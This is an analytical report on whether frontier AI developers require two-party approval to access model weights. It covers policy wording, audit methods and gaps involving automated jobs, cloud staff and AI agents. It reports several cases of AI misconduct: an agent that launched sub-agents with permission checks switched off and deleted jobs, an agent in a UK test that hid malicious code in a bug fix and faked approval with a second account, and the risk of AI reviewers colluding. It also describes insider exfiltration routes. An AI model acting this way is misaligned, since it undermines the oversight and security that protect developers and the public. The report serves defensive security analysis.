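Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, has a separate policy called the Frontier Safety Framework. According to METR, version 3.0 is built around "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. A model reaches the level for weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The framework also has levels for models that could speed up AI research or act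 against their developers' intentions. METR lists weight security among the framework's elements, but that doesn't establish whether Google DeepMind requires a second approver.

### What naming a RAND level implies

If a developer names a RAND level instead of listing its security controls, readers may wrongly infer that the developer has promised two-party approval. The levels are goals, and RAND mentions a second approver only in its detailed benchmark, which is a list of suggested measures.

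If a developer said, "Our security for this model aligns with SL3," it would be committing only to SL3's goal, which it might pursue with sealed hardware or a very short list of authorized staff. It would be claiming much more if it said, "We have implemented every measure in RAND's SL3 benchmark," because the benchmark includes rules for approving code changes and full copies of the weights.

If a framework names SL2, even adopting the whole benchmark would not require a second approver, because RAND's list for that level does not include one. To assess any framework that names RAND levels, including Google DeepMind's, a reader therefore needs to know which level applies to which models and whether the developer has adopted the benchmark or only the goal.

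### The other frameworks

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. Besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, these were Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, G42 and Naver. Every policy except Naver's includes what METR calls "model weight security", meaning measures to keep unauthorized people away from the weights.

That category is too broad to show whether a company uses two-party control, since encryption, locked doors and background checks would all fit it. A second approver mainly restrains people who already have permission to ask for the weights, and a policy could cover hackers in detail without addressing the risk from those insiders. METR's count therefore doesn't show whether any of the other developers requires a second approver.

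Developers' policies set different triggers for stronger safeguards. Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk for each dangerous capability. On its weapons scale, high risk includes giving someone with a scientific education meaningful help in making and delivering a known weapon. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once tests show that a model has crossed one of its Critical Capability Thresholds. Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". METR found no capability thresholds in the policies of NVIDIA, Cohere and Naver.

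The same promise about approvals could start to apply at very different times at two companies. A company that sets a high threshold, or interprets its test results generously, could keep its promise for years without having to ask for a second approval.

METR's survey is also a year old. It lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, and it predates OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The best place to look for newer wording is now the frameworks that large developers publish under California's law, which took effect in January 2026.

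Mistral and the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not among METR's twelve. Their absence and the gap in Naver's policy don't show that these companies lack two-party control. A company may keep its defenses secret to avoid helping attackers. It may also require a colleague to review every code change, as many software firms do, but not think to mention this in a policy about catastrophic risk. Still, when a company says nothing, outsiders have no statement to test or promise to hold it to.

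### The statements side by side

The table puts the statements about approvals next to the broader ones that readers might mistake for them.

| Developer | Document and date | Wording | Promise or claim | Acts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 report, May 2025 | A "second party" authorizes access | Claim | Access to model weights |
| OpenAI | Research infrastructure account, June 2024 | "requires multi-party approval" | Claim | Gaining access to weight storage; merging code into the deployment branch |
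| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Access "may require additional approvals"; changes "should undergo multi-person approval" | Promise, for High models | Access to models; changes to critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | "e.g., … multi-party approval" | Claim | Access to unreleased weights, with no list of acts |
| OpenAI | Statement on pacing, August 2026 | "reduce standing privileges"; no mention of a second approver | Claim | Permissions in the research environment |
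| Google | Google Cloud's statement on staff access | Another person must approve | Claim | Access to customers' data |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, G42 | Safety policies in METR's survey, December 2025 | Weight security in some form; the count doesn't single out approval rules | Mostly promises | Not settled by the count |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework, same survey | No weight-security element in the count | Neither | None |

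Of the developers in the table, only Anthropic and OpenAI say they have a working rule that covers access to weights. Their wording differs too much for a useful ranking. OpenAI's 2024 account is firmer about code changes, while Anthropic's is clearer that two people are enough and that each request needs approval. OpenAI's account is also older, and the company has since rebuilt much of its research environment, so it may have changed the system described there.

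### Developers that publish their weights

Meta, Mistral and several Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their models. Requiring a second person to approve read access serves no purpose once anyone can download the weights. For these companies, the requirement matters only before a release and for models they decide not to release.

Security still matters before release, because a company may be testing whether a model is too dangerous to publish. If someone stole the model during those tests, the company would no longer control that decision. RAND cites leaks of a Meta model and a Mistral model, which show that companies known for open models can also lose control of one.

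Before a developer releases an open model, an employee who can alter the weights alone could plant a hidden behavior in a file that thousands of people then download. Uploading the weights should also require two people, because nobody can recall them once they are published. For a developer of open models, requiring a second approval to change and publish the weights may matter more than requiring one to read them to prevent theft.

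## Cases where it is unclear whether the rule applies

Anthropic and OpenAI have each claimed, roughly, that access to model weights requires two people. Anthropic repeated the claim in its August 2026 Risk Report, which lists two-party approval for weight access among ten security controls, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so readers can't tell whether this control has a caveat.

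The rule is easy to apply when an engineer asks to open a weight file, but much harder when a program, another company's technician or an AI agent reads the file, or when someone uses the model without accessing the file.

### Programs that read the weights all day

A serving system loads the weights from storage into the memory of its AI chips to answer users, and reloads them whenever a server restarts. A training run continuously reads and rewrites the weights and saves a copy at intervals. Nobody asks permission for these operations. If 1,000 servers each loaded the weights once a day and every load needed approval, requests would arrive about 86 seconds apart, and the approvers would soon stop reading them.

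The practical alternative is to give the program its own account with standing access. Anthropic's published rule covers "any employee needing access", which as worded leaves out such accounts. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it cut back the human and automated accounts that had standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. Such automated accounts therefore existed alongside the two-party rule, and some probably remain. The human accounts are more surprising, since Anthropic's 2025 rule gives employees only temporary access to weights. The two statements may still be consistent, because some of those accounts may have reached only customer data, and a person can have access to a system without permission to read the weights on it.

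Standing access for a program is dangerous if one person can redirect the program. Suppose a nightly job copies the newest weights to every data center that serves users, and a settings file lists the destinations. If an engineer adds their own storage account to the list, the job sends a full copy there that night. The engineer never requested access to the weights, and the access log records only an authorized program doing its usual work.

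For automated access, then, the second approval has to cover control of the job. One person could take control in several ways.

| What one person might do | What should need a second approval |
|---|---|
| Edit the job's code | Putting the new code into use |
| Edit its settings, such as where copies go | Changing the settings |
| Borrow the job's credentials, or log in to its machine | Acting under the job's account |
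| Start a different job under the same account | Launching any job that can read the weights |

The rules on code changes in RAND's SL3 and at OpenAI cover the first row. They cover the second row only if settings count as code, and they may not cover the last two at all.

Weights can leak even when reviewers carefully approve every change. Thiergart and colleagues warn about "composition attacks", in which an attacker gets data out by combining operations that are each authorized. For example, one approved program writes part of the weights to a temporary file to check it for errors, and another uploads temporary files to help with debugging. Reviewers could approve both programs in good faith. Thiergart and colleagues write that the security features of current AI chips don't prevent such attacks. They see promise in chips that verify the sequence of tasks, and in running only bundled operations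 that someone has checked for leaks, both individually and in combination.

A developer could settle most of these cases with one sentence: "A second person must approve before anyone changes the code, settings or destinations of a job that can read the weights, starts such a job, or acts under its account." People do these things far less often than programs read weights, so an approver would have time to review each request.

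### Cloud and data center staff

Leading developers run many of their models on servers owned by other companies. Such a provider's administrators control the software that the developer's own software runs on, its technicians can open the servers, and its executives can give orders to both groups. None of them would normally have to use the developer's approval system.

Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have "equivalent security controls". Its nine examples include code review by more than one party and "access approval controls for model deployments", but not two-party approval for reading weights. Deployment approval determines whether a model goes onto the partner's machines, but wouldn't stop an administrator from reading the weights once they were there. The list is only illustrative, so Anthropic may require more from its partners than it has published.

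The SL5 draft gives some idea of a stricter rule. Its escort requirement also covers vendors' technicians, and someone would have to log everything they did. Few ordinary data centers could do this for every repair.

A post on the forum LessWrong prompted a dispute over whether Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers corporate spies at cloud companies. A commenter who seemed to write for Anthropic first argued that such spies fell under the standard's exclusion of insiders with access to "systems that process model weights". The post's author replied that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would expect it to exclude 50 to 100.

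That difference could matter a great deal. If each person independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to steal the weights, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 7% with 75 people and 92% with 2,500. (An attempt may fail, of course, and many people who can reach a machine couldn't get the weights out of it.)

The commenter didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to weights. They had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with that authorization. Even after asking around, they weren't sure why the policy referred to "systems" instead. The author thought this reading made Anthropic's position worse. If the exclusion for insiders doesn't cover technicians who can reach the machines but lack authorization, Anthropic has promised to stop them, and the author doubted that it could. The commenter had the impression that Anthropic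 was highly protected against such people, but acknowledged not knowing all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

Another participant defended the cloud companies, arguing that physical access to a machine is very different from being able to read what is on it. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can read customers' data, and an outside security firm found no gaps in the design. The author replied that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have often defeated its protections, and thought a mildly sophisticated team could extract unencrypted weights from a typical rack running Anthropic's models.

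These arguments mostly concern different attackers. The Nitro design is good evidence about what an administrator at a keyboard can do, at least at Amazon. On attackers who can physically open the server, the author has some support from Thiergart and colleagues, who write that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. Amazon's design also reveals little about other providers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect, partly because it is adding computers at providers whose security varies in maturity.

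The author seems to have the better argument about what the policy means. Anthropic attached its definitions of insiders to the words "internal employees", and a Google technician is not an internal employee of Anthropic. But neither side had the evidence to determine whether Anthropic was breaking its promise. The ambiguity remains, because Anthropic still excludes sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 protections.

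A clearer rule would identify the people it covers by what they can access: "This rule covers anyone who can log in to, or physically open, a machine that holds unencrypted weights, whoever employs them. At least one approver must work for the developer." The developer's approver is needed because an executive at the provider could get around the provider's own two-party rule by ordering one subordinate to request access and another to approve it. The developer could enforce this requirement by keeping the decryption keys. But a technician could still open a machine without requesting access, so the rule would also need escorts in the machine room or chips that keep the weights encrypted outside their own tamper-resistant hardware.

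### AI agents that ask or approve

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with some independence, now do a lot of the work that two-party rules are meant to govern. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an article about the same Risk Report, reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. If an engineer asks Claude for a change and a second copy of Claude approves it, the change has arguably involved two parties, even though only one person took part.

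An AI agent would have trouble requesting access to Anthropic's model weights on its own, because the 2025 rule requires someone to touch a physical security key. But an engineer could touch the key, get a few hours of access and let an agent use the session. The approver would have agreed to the engineer's stated reason without knowing that an agent would decide what to do during the session.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a similar failure at Anthropic, although nothing in the published account suggests that it involved weights. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found out when one of these deleted a large number of jobs. It believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring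 record that could confirm this. It has since added controls that it says would very likely have kept the checks on. In its August 31 statement, Anthropic says it is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It doesn't say there whether an agent may request or approve access to weights.

There is a reasonable case for using AI models as approvers. A model can read every line of a long change at any hour, and it doesn't risk its career by refusing an executive's request. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer than they should have been.

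The case against counting an AI model as the second party is that it may fail in the same way as the agent it checks. Two copies of one model have the same blind spots, much as two approvers' identical workstations have the same vulnerabilities. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on models that companies use internally, warns that models could collude if developers use AI to assess the risks of other models. An outside attacker could also exploit an AI reviewer. Thiergart and colleagues say developers should screen code for inputs designed to compromise AI-based code review. They also treat misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) as "a distinct form of insider threat", but version 0.1 of their draft has no measures specific to them.

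Approval from two accounts may not mean approval from two independent parties. In a July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, with the models' usual safeguards removed and internet access switched on. In ten runs, agents acted against real targets online. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change to a public software project, hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, and used a second account that it controlled to fake approval for the change. This doesn't show that an agent could defeat a developer's internal system, because opening a second account on a public website is far easier than obtaining a second employee's account and security key.

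How much an AI reviewer helps depends on whether it can approve a request or only block one. Suppose a human approver misses 20% of bad requests, an AI reviewer misses 10%, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Bad requests that get through |
|---|---|
| The person and the AI must both approve | 2% |
| The AI approves alone | 10% |
| The person approves alone | 20% |
| Either one may approve | 28% |

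The last arrangement is the worst because a bad request needs to get past only the person or the AI, not both. A company could easily adopt it by accident, for example by letting AI approve requests whenever no colleague is available. If the person tends to trust the AI's approvals, the person's mistakes and the AI's are no longer independent, and the 2% in the first row is too low.

Existing wording mostly suggests that approvers must be human. NIST refers to "two authorized individuals", and the SL5 draft requires custodians to be interviewed and supply references, which a model can't do in any ordinary sense. Anthropic's term, "second party", is looser. Anthropic also seems to have expanded its use of AI review. In 2025 it described Claude as helping with routine changes, and by August 2026 it reported automated review of infrastructure code changes before they take effect, without specifying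 whether a person must also approve them.

A developer could remove the doubt by writing: "Both parties must be people. An agent counts as the person whose authority it uses. AI may block a request but may not supply either approval, and nobody may pass their access to an agent unless the approver has agreed." Without the limit on passing access to agents, two people could approve every request and the developer could still not know which person or agent was reading the weights.

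### Using a model without holding its weights

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the release. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that they guessed where to find the model from details of Anthropic's past practices, which had leaked in a breach at Mercor, an AI training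 startup.

Anthropic's Risk Report describes what is probably the same incident, though the details differ. In that account, contractors working for data-labeling vendors exploited a weakness in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. The Next Web adds that the model was running without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. It says nobody took model weights.

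A two-party rule on weight access would not have covered this incident, and Anthropic's approval system could have worked perfectly throughout. The users sent prompts and received answers, while the weights stayed where they were. The serving system read the weights under its standing permission, as it would for a legitimate customer.

Loose wording makes it easy to miss the difference between using a model and reading its weights. "Unauthorized access to the model" sounds like theft of the weights, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls the incident a "reported breach of Anthropic's systems", although Anthropic said it had no sign that its own systems were affected. The word "model" can also make a promise broader. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that "access to models" may require additional approvals, which could cover using a model as well as reading its weights.

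Requiring two-party control for every use of a model would be impractical. People working for Anthropic's vendors exchanged about 133 million messages with its models through its feedback platforms over eleven months, or roughly 400,000 a day. It could make sense to require a second approval before giving a company or person access to a restricted model. Even that might not have helped in April because, according to Anthropic, the contractors took a key without asking for one. A key that worked only for the models they needed for their assigned tasks would probably have helped more.

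Unauthorized use is usually less serious than theft because the developer can cut it off, but it can still do lasting damage. A dangerous answer can't be withdrawn, and someone who collects enough answers can train another model on them, a method called distillation. Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one involving about 10,000 or more transcripts and a real improvement in the other model's abilities in areas such as hacking or biology. An attacker could do all of this without requesting the weights.

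A developer that wants to cover both dangers therefore needs two rules. One could require two people to approve any access that lets someone read, copy or alter the weights. The other could require two people to approve giving any person or organization the use of a restricted model for a named purpose and a fixed period. Neither rule would stop an approved contractor from sharing a login with friends. To catch that, the developer would have to notice unusual use, and the group in the Mythos case reportedly stayed away from hacking tasks to avoid detection.

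## What evidence would show that the rule is enforced

A developer can write a clear rule about weight access and still fail to enforce it. The claim that a company has two-party control supports the conclusion that no one person can take the weights only if five premises are true, and each premise needs its own test.

| Premise | Main test | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows where every copy is | Inventory of copies, checked against other records | A saved copy on a research cluster that the inventory omits |
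| Every route to a copy passes through the control | Review of permissions and configuration; red-teaming with an employee's credentials | A backup account that can read the files directly |
| The system refuses requests that lack a second approval | Supervised attempt by one person | The file opens |
| Changing the control's own settings takes two people | Supervised attempt to change them; review of past changes | An administrator adds an approver alone |
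| Exceptions are few, and the developer records them | Comparison of storage logs with approval records | Someone read the files with no approval and no recorded exception |

Even if all five premises hold, they support only the conclusion that nobody can reach the weights unless a second person agrees. The approver may still have believed a false reason for the request, and an engineer with a valid approval may be alone with the files for hours.

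One weak premise can leave the whole conclusion in doubt. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure of each of four premises but only 50% sure of a fifth, that the inventory is complete. If these doubts are independent, the assessor should be about 48% sure of the conclusion. More testing of the approval system would barely change that figure, but searching for forgotten backups might.

Auditors also ask whether a control failed in design or in operation. Under the US Government Accountability Office's financial audit manual (GAO, 2026), a control is deficient in design if it wouldn't achieve its purpose even when it worked as intended. A rule that leaves out backups is deficient in this way. If the rule covers backups but the software sometimes skips the check, the deficiency is in operation. GAO also considers a control deficient in operation if the person performing it lacks the authority or competence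 to do so effectively, which arguably describes an approver who can't tell whether a debugging job needs the raw weights.

### Finding the copies and the routes to them

An auditor can't tell from an inventory alone whether a copy is missing. The *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, tell auditors to compare the developer's list of models with training job logs, model repositories and deployment pipelines. This comparison is meant to examine how developers build models, but it would also work for copies of weights. A training run that lasted 30 days and saved its progress every six hours would have produced 120 copies. The inventory should list each one or record its deletion.

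The large size of the weight files also makes unauthorized duplication easier to monitor, according to RAND. An auditor can look for storage areas that hold far more data than their stated purpose explains. This works less well for compressed versions, and not at all for a disconnected drive that no system has recorded. Such checks can make an inventory more credible, but no test can prove that it is complete.

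For each known copy, the auditor then lists every account that can read, copy or decrypt it, and every account that can grant those permissions. The list should come from the storage service's settings rather than the company's policy document, because people often have permissions that nobody meant to give them. An engineer might belong to a group that belongs to another group with read access, or hold an administrator role over the whole cloud account. Any account that can reach the files without a second approval has a bypass, which RAND's rule on code changes forbids. The auditor also needs the history of these settings, since permissions may have been broader before the review.

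Red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, can find routes to the weights that the permission review missed. The testers get an employee's account and laptop and try to reach a marked dummy file that has the same protections as the weights. They test the second approval itself if the account belongs to an engineer who can request the weights. If it belongs to an accountant, they mostly test the barriers around the approval system.

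Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that outside testers simulate attacks on it to check that its safeguards work. It also reported that outside audits of its initial ASL-3 controls had produced important suggestions for improving their design. It didn't publish what the testers found or say whether any of them started with the credentials of someone who could request the weights.

If a red team reaches the file, it has proved that a bypass exists. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that none exists. For example, if an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a bypass exists, and that the team would find an existing one 60% of the time, a failed attempt should lower the 30% to about 15%. The size of the drop depends mainly on how good the testers were, how long they had and what the developer forbade them to try, so a published result is hard to use without those details.

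### Watching one person try

The most direct test is to have one authorized engineer try to open a file without help while an auditor watches. The developer puts a dummy file in the weight store, and the auditor confirms that its settings match those of the real weights. The engineer then tries to open it:

1. without making a request
2. after making a request that nobody has approved
3. after trying to approve their own request
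4. after a colleague has approved the request
5. after that approval has expired

Only the fourth attempt should succeed. Without that success, the refusals might mean only that the service was down or that someone had mistyped the file's name. Afterward, the auditor looks for all five attempts in the log. If one is missing, the log is incomplete, and any later test that relies on the log is weaker.

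Software usually treats identical requests identically, so repeating the same attempt 100 times adds little evidence, and it is better to vary the attempts. A developer that stores weights at four sites and offers two tools for reaching them would need 24 versions of the test to cover reading, copying and altering the weights with each tool at each site. It should also repeat the tests after any major change to the system.

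The fourth premise calls for a similar attempt on the control itself. A single administrator tries to add an approver, extend the time limit or switch off the check on a test version of the system, where success would do no harm. The auditor then compares the history of the real system's settings with the record of approved changes, because an attempt in June would not reveal if someone had switched the check off for one night in April and restored it by morning.

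### How much a sample of approvals can show

A supervised attempt covers one day. To judge operating effectiveness over a longer period, auditors often check a random sample of past cases.

Suppose 1% of the access grants in the log lacked a valid second approval. The chance that a randomly chosen grant is sound is then 99%, and the chance that 60 of them are all sound is 0.99^60, or about 55%. So an auditor who checked 60 would find at least one bad grant with a probability of only 45%. (This assumes that the log is much longer than the sample.)

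| Grants checked | Chance of finding at least one bad grant if 1% are bad |
|---|---|
| 23 | 21% |
| 48 | 38% |
| 60 | 45% |
| 300 | 95% |

The two smallest samples come from an audit handbook by the US housing department (HUD, 2011). It gives sample sizes for auditors who want 90% confidence and expect to find no exceptions: 48 if they can tolerate an exception rate of 5%, and 23 if they can tolerate 10%. Similarly, *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company audits, suggests that a tolerable rate of 5% or less might be reasonable when the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when other evidence is available.

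Those rates make some sense in accounting because, as the PCAOB points out, a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper. Access to weights is different because one bad grant can be enough for an irreversible theft. If a developer made 1,000 grants in a year, a tolerance of 5% would allow 50 without a second approval. If only one of the 1,000 grants were bad, even a sample of 300 would have only a 30% chance of including it.

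Checking every grant is better than checking a sample. The PCAOB justifies sampling by the cost and time of examining everything, but a short program could compare 1,000 grants with their approvals in seconds. For each grant, it would check that the approver was authorized at the time, was not the requester, and approved access to that particular file before the access began.

Sampling is more useful for things that a program can't check well, such as whether the stated reason was true. An auditor could choose 60 grants at random and ask each engineer and approver separately what the work was for. If many approvers didn't know what the work was for, the second approval would be a formality, even though every record was in order.

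### Access that nobody logged

The log doesn't record access that never needed a grant. If an engineer reads a nightly backup of the weights under ordinary permissions, the approval system receives no request and creates no record. The auditor could find all 1,000 grants in order and still be unable to discover the backup from the log.

Auditors have the same problem with missing entries. The PCAOB standard explains that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, for instance, the auditor can start from the company's shipping documents, which should list the goods shipped even if the sale wasn't recorded.

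For weights, the storage service's own log of which account read which file takes the place of the shipping documents. The auditor starts with each read and looks for a grant that covers that person, file and time. Suppose that over six months the approval system recorded 212 grants and the storage service logged 3,400 reads by employees' accounts. Of these reads, 3,391 fall within a grant and six belong to a recorded emergency. The other three are unexplained and point to a bypass that the auditor could not have found by checking only the 212 grants.

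For automated jobs, which have no individual approvals, the auditor can instead match each job to the approved code, settings and launch behind it.

A storage log also won't include reads from a copy kept elsewhere, or data that a technician takes directly from a server. The auditor can also compare it with records of large outgoing transfers and, if the weights are encrypted, with the log of the service that releases decryption keys. These comparisons are much more reliable if a different administrator controls each log, since anyone who could edit all of them could make them agree.

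The same work produces a count of exceptions. Two emergency overrides in six months, each reviewed afterward, would be consistent with a strong rule, while two a day would suggest that staff use the override for routine access.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates cover

Developers often cite SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates as evidence of good security. Both involve outside audits, but a company can have them without an auditor testing who can read its model weights.

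In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls against criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. According to the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), a Type 1 report covers the design of the controls. A Type 2 report also gives an opinion on whether they worked throughout a stated period, and describes the auditor's tests and results. A Type 2 report that covered two-party control over weights would provide the kind of evidence that is missing from the public record.

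Whether a SOC 2 report covers the two-party rule depends largely on the company. The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) explains that management describes the system, and the auditor tests the controls in that description to find out whether the company kept its commitments to customers and met its system's requirements. Customers mostly want their own data kept safe, so a company could satisfy them without mentioning its weights. The company can also leave a supplier's services out of the description, such as those of the cloud company whose servers hold the weights.

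The AICPA criteria cover access restrictions and unauthorized changes to systems. Their "points of focus" are suggestions about what to consider, and an auditor doesn't have to assess each one. A developer can choose whether to include weights, since the confidentiality criteria can apply to trade secrets and intellectual property.

GAO tells its auditors to decline to give an opinion on financial controls if a restriction keeps them from doing the necessary work. But if a company describes a smaller system, the auditor may be able to test all of it and give a clean opinion. Readers can find out what the opinion covers only from the system description, which usually gets less attention than the certificate.

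ISO 27001 is even less specific about individual controls. ISO, the international standards body, says it covers managing information security risks and lists 93 controls. To get a certificate, an organization needs a working process for assessing its risks and for choosing and reviewing its controls. *ISO 27001 Certification* (Tamura, 2025) explains that the organization decides what the certificate covers and may limit it to one product. It can also change that scope between assessments. The standard doesn't specify how to design a control, so a company could restrict access to its weights without requiring a second approver and still be certified.

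Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate, an ISO 42001 certificate for AI management and a STAR Level 2 listing from the Cloud Security Alliance. These may not be four separate checks, because the Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* refers to ISO 42001. Anthropic did not say that any of them covered two-party control over weights.

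A support page that lists most of these credentials says it concerns Anthropic's commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, through which other companies' software uses its models. The service description in the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) places all API processing within Anthropic's "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". A model can't answer requests unless its weights are loaded, so that environment probably holds at least some copies. However, the auditor may not have tested a second approval there, and copies on research and training systems may be outside the environment.

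OpenAI is more open about what its audits cover. Its *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the products covered by each audit, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding tool Codex, but has no entry for model weights or for the supercomputers on which OpenAI trains its models. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest SOC 2 report covers July 1, 2025, to June 30, 2026. That report might cover access to the weights behind the listed products, but the list doesn't show whether it does.

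In its guidelines, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors of model developers to confirm that outside audits cover training environments. Someone with access to a developer's SOC 2 report should first check that the report covers those environments, then look for the second approval among the listed controls, the auditor's test of it, any exceptions and any suppliers left out. If the report doesn't list the approval, a clean opinion is almost no evidence that the developer enforces it.

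The Department of Labor's comparison also describes SOC for Cybersecurity, a less common examination that might suit this purpose better. It normally covers an organization's whole security program, including controls that suppliers operate, and its report is suitable for the general public. But a company can narrow this scope too, and the report doesn't have to describe the auditor's tests, whereas a SOC 2 Type 2 report does.

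### Proving a fact without revealing the whole system

Tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation could let a developer prove particular facts about its access records and the code that guards its weights without revealing the rest.

A tamper-evident log uses hashes, short fingerprints that a computer calculates from data. Changing even one character of the data changes the fingerprint. Each entry in the log includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so the latest fingerprint depends on the whole history. If a developer sends the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every evening and an employee later deletes the record of an access grant, the fingerprints after that record will no longer match those the auditor received. The auditor can detect the change without having seen the entries in advance.

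A variation lets the developer reveal one entry and keep the others secret. The computer combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one fingerprint is left. To prove that a particular grant is in a log of 212, the developer shows the auditor that grant and eight fingerprints. For a log of a million entries, the developer would need to show about 20 fingerprints. Web browsers rely on public logs of this type to help detect improperly issued website certificates.

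Such a log proves that nobody has altered an entry since the developer sent out the fingerprint, but not that the entry was true or that every access was recorded. An employee could change an entry before that evening's fingerprint went out, so shorter intervals between fingerprints are safer. If each approval carries a digital signature, the auditor can verify that the signatures came from two different keys, but not that two different people held the keys. A dishonest developer could keep two versions of the log and show them to different auditors, who would find out only if they compared fingerprints.

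Hardware attestation is a way to check what software a machine is running. When the machine starts, a protected chip takes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. An outside reviewer could read the code of a program that decrypts weights only with two signed approvals, build the program from that code, and publish only its fingerprint. Anyone who trusts the reviewer and the chip's maker could then check that a given machine started with that program, without seeing the code. The developer can also use this check to enforce the rule, by having its key service release the decryption key only to machines that pass.

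Attestation can confirm a program's fingerprint, but the program may still contain a flaw that the reviewer missed. Its behavior may also depend on settings that the fingerprint doesn't cover, such as the list of approvers. Commercial AI chips are still vulnerable to the physical and composition attacks that Thiergart and colleagues describe, so attestation is weaker evidence that the rule would stop a technician who can open the server than that it would stop an administrator who only has software access.

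Neither technology can show that no other copy of the weights exists. A developer could prove that 1,000 machines run the approved program and that its log is intact, while an old backup sat on a machine outside both systems. An outsider would still need the inventory, the records to check it against and enough access to look for copies the developer had forgotten.

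## Who can look inside, and what they have been allowed to see

To run these tests, a checker needs to see accounts, settings and logs inside the developer's systems. The public learns the result only if the checker is free to publish it. Several groups have some of that access, but none appears to have published a test of two-party control over model weights.

| Checker | Basis for access | What it may publish | Can it see who opened the weights? |
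|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial auditors | Contract with the developer | A certificate; the detailed report usually stays confidential | If the contract covers weights |
| METR at Anthropic | Contract, since October 2026 | Its findings, after redactions in set categories | Not ruled out |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Contracts, announced November 2026 | Their findings, after redactions and possible delays | Depends on each agreed scope |
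| UK and US government testers | Voluntary agreements | Depends on the agreement | Their main work is testing models |
| European Commission | EU AI Act | Conclusions, without trade secrets | Yes, if it needs the records to judge compliance |
| State attorneys general | Investigations under state law | Court filings and settlements | Yes, in an investigation |
| Employees | Their jobs | Reports to authorities have the most legal protection | Depends on the job |
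| Investors | None | They read the company's own filings | No |

### Auditors and embedded assessors

Commercial auditors may already have tested the requirement for a second approval at Anthropic or OpenAI. The public probably wouldn't know, because a SOC 2 report normally goes only to customers and others who agree to keep it confidential. A large customer could look for the control in the report but couldn't disclose what it found.

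METR's access at Anthropic is broader. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in categories defined in advance, and it decides whether a fact falls into one.

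The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture among the things Anthropic withholds from METR's team. It doesn't mention security records, so the team could ask for the log of who opened the weights. But if Anthropic's own risk assessors can't read that log, METR's staff may not be able to either. METR is allowed to report on Anthropic's level of risk, its incidents and how its safeguards work. Two-party control would count as a safeguard, but these terms don't require METR to examine it.

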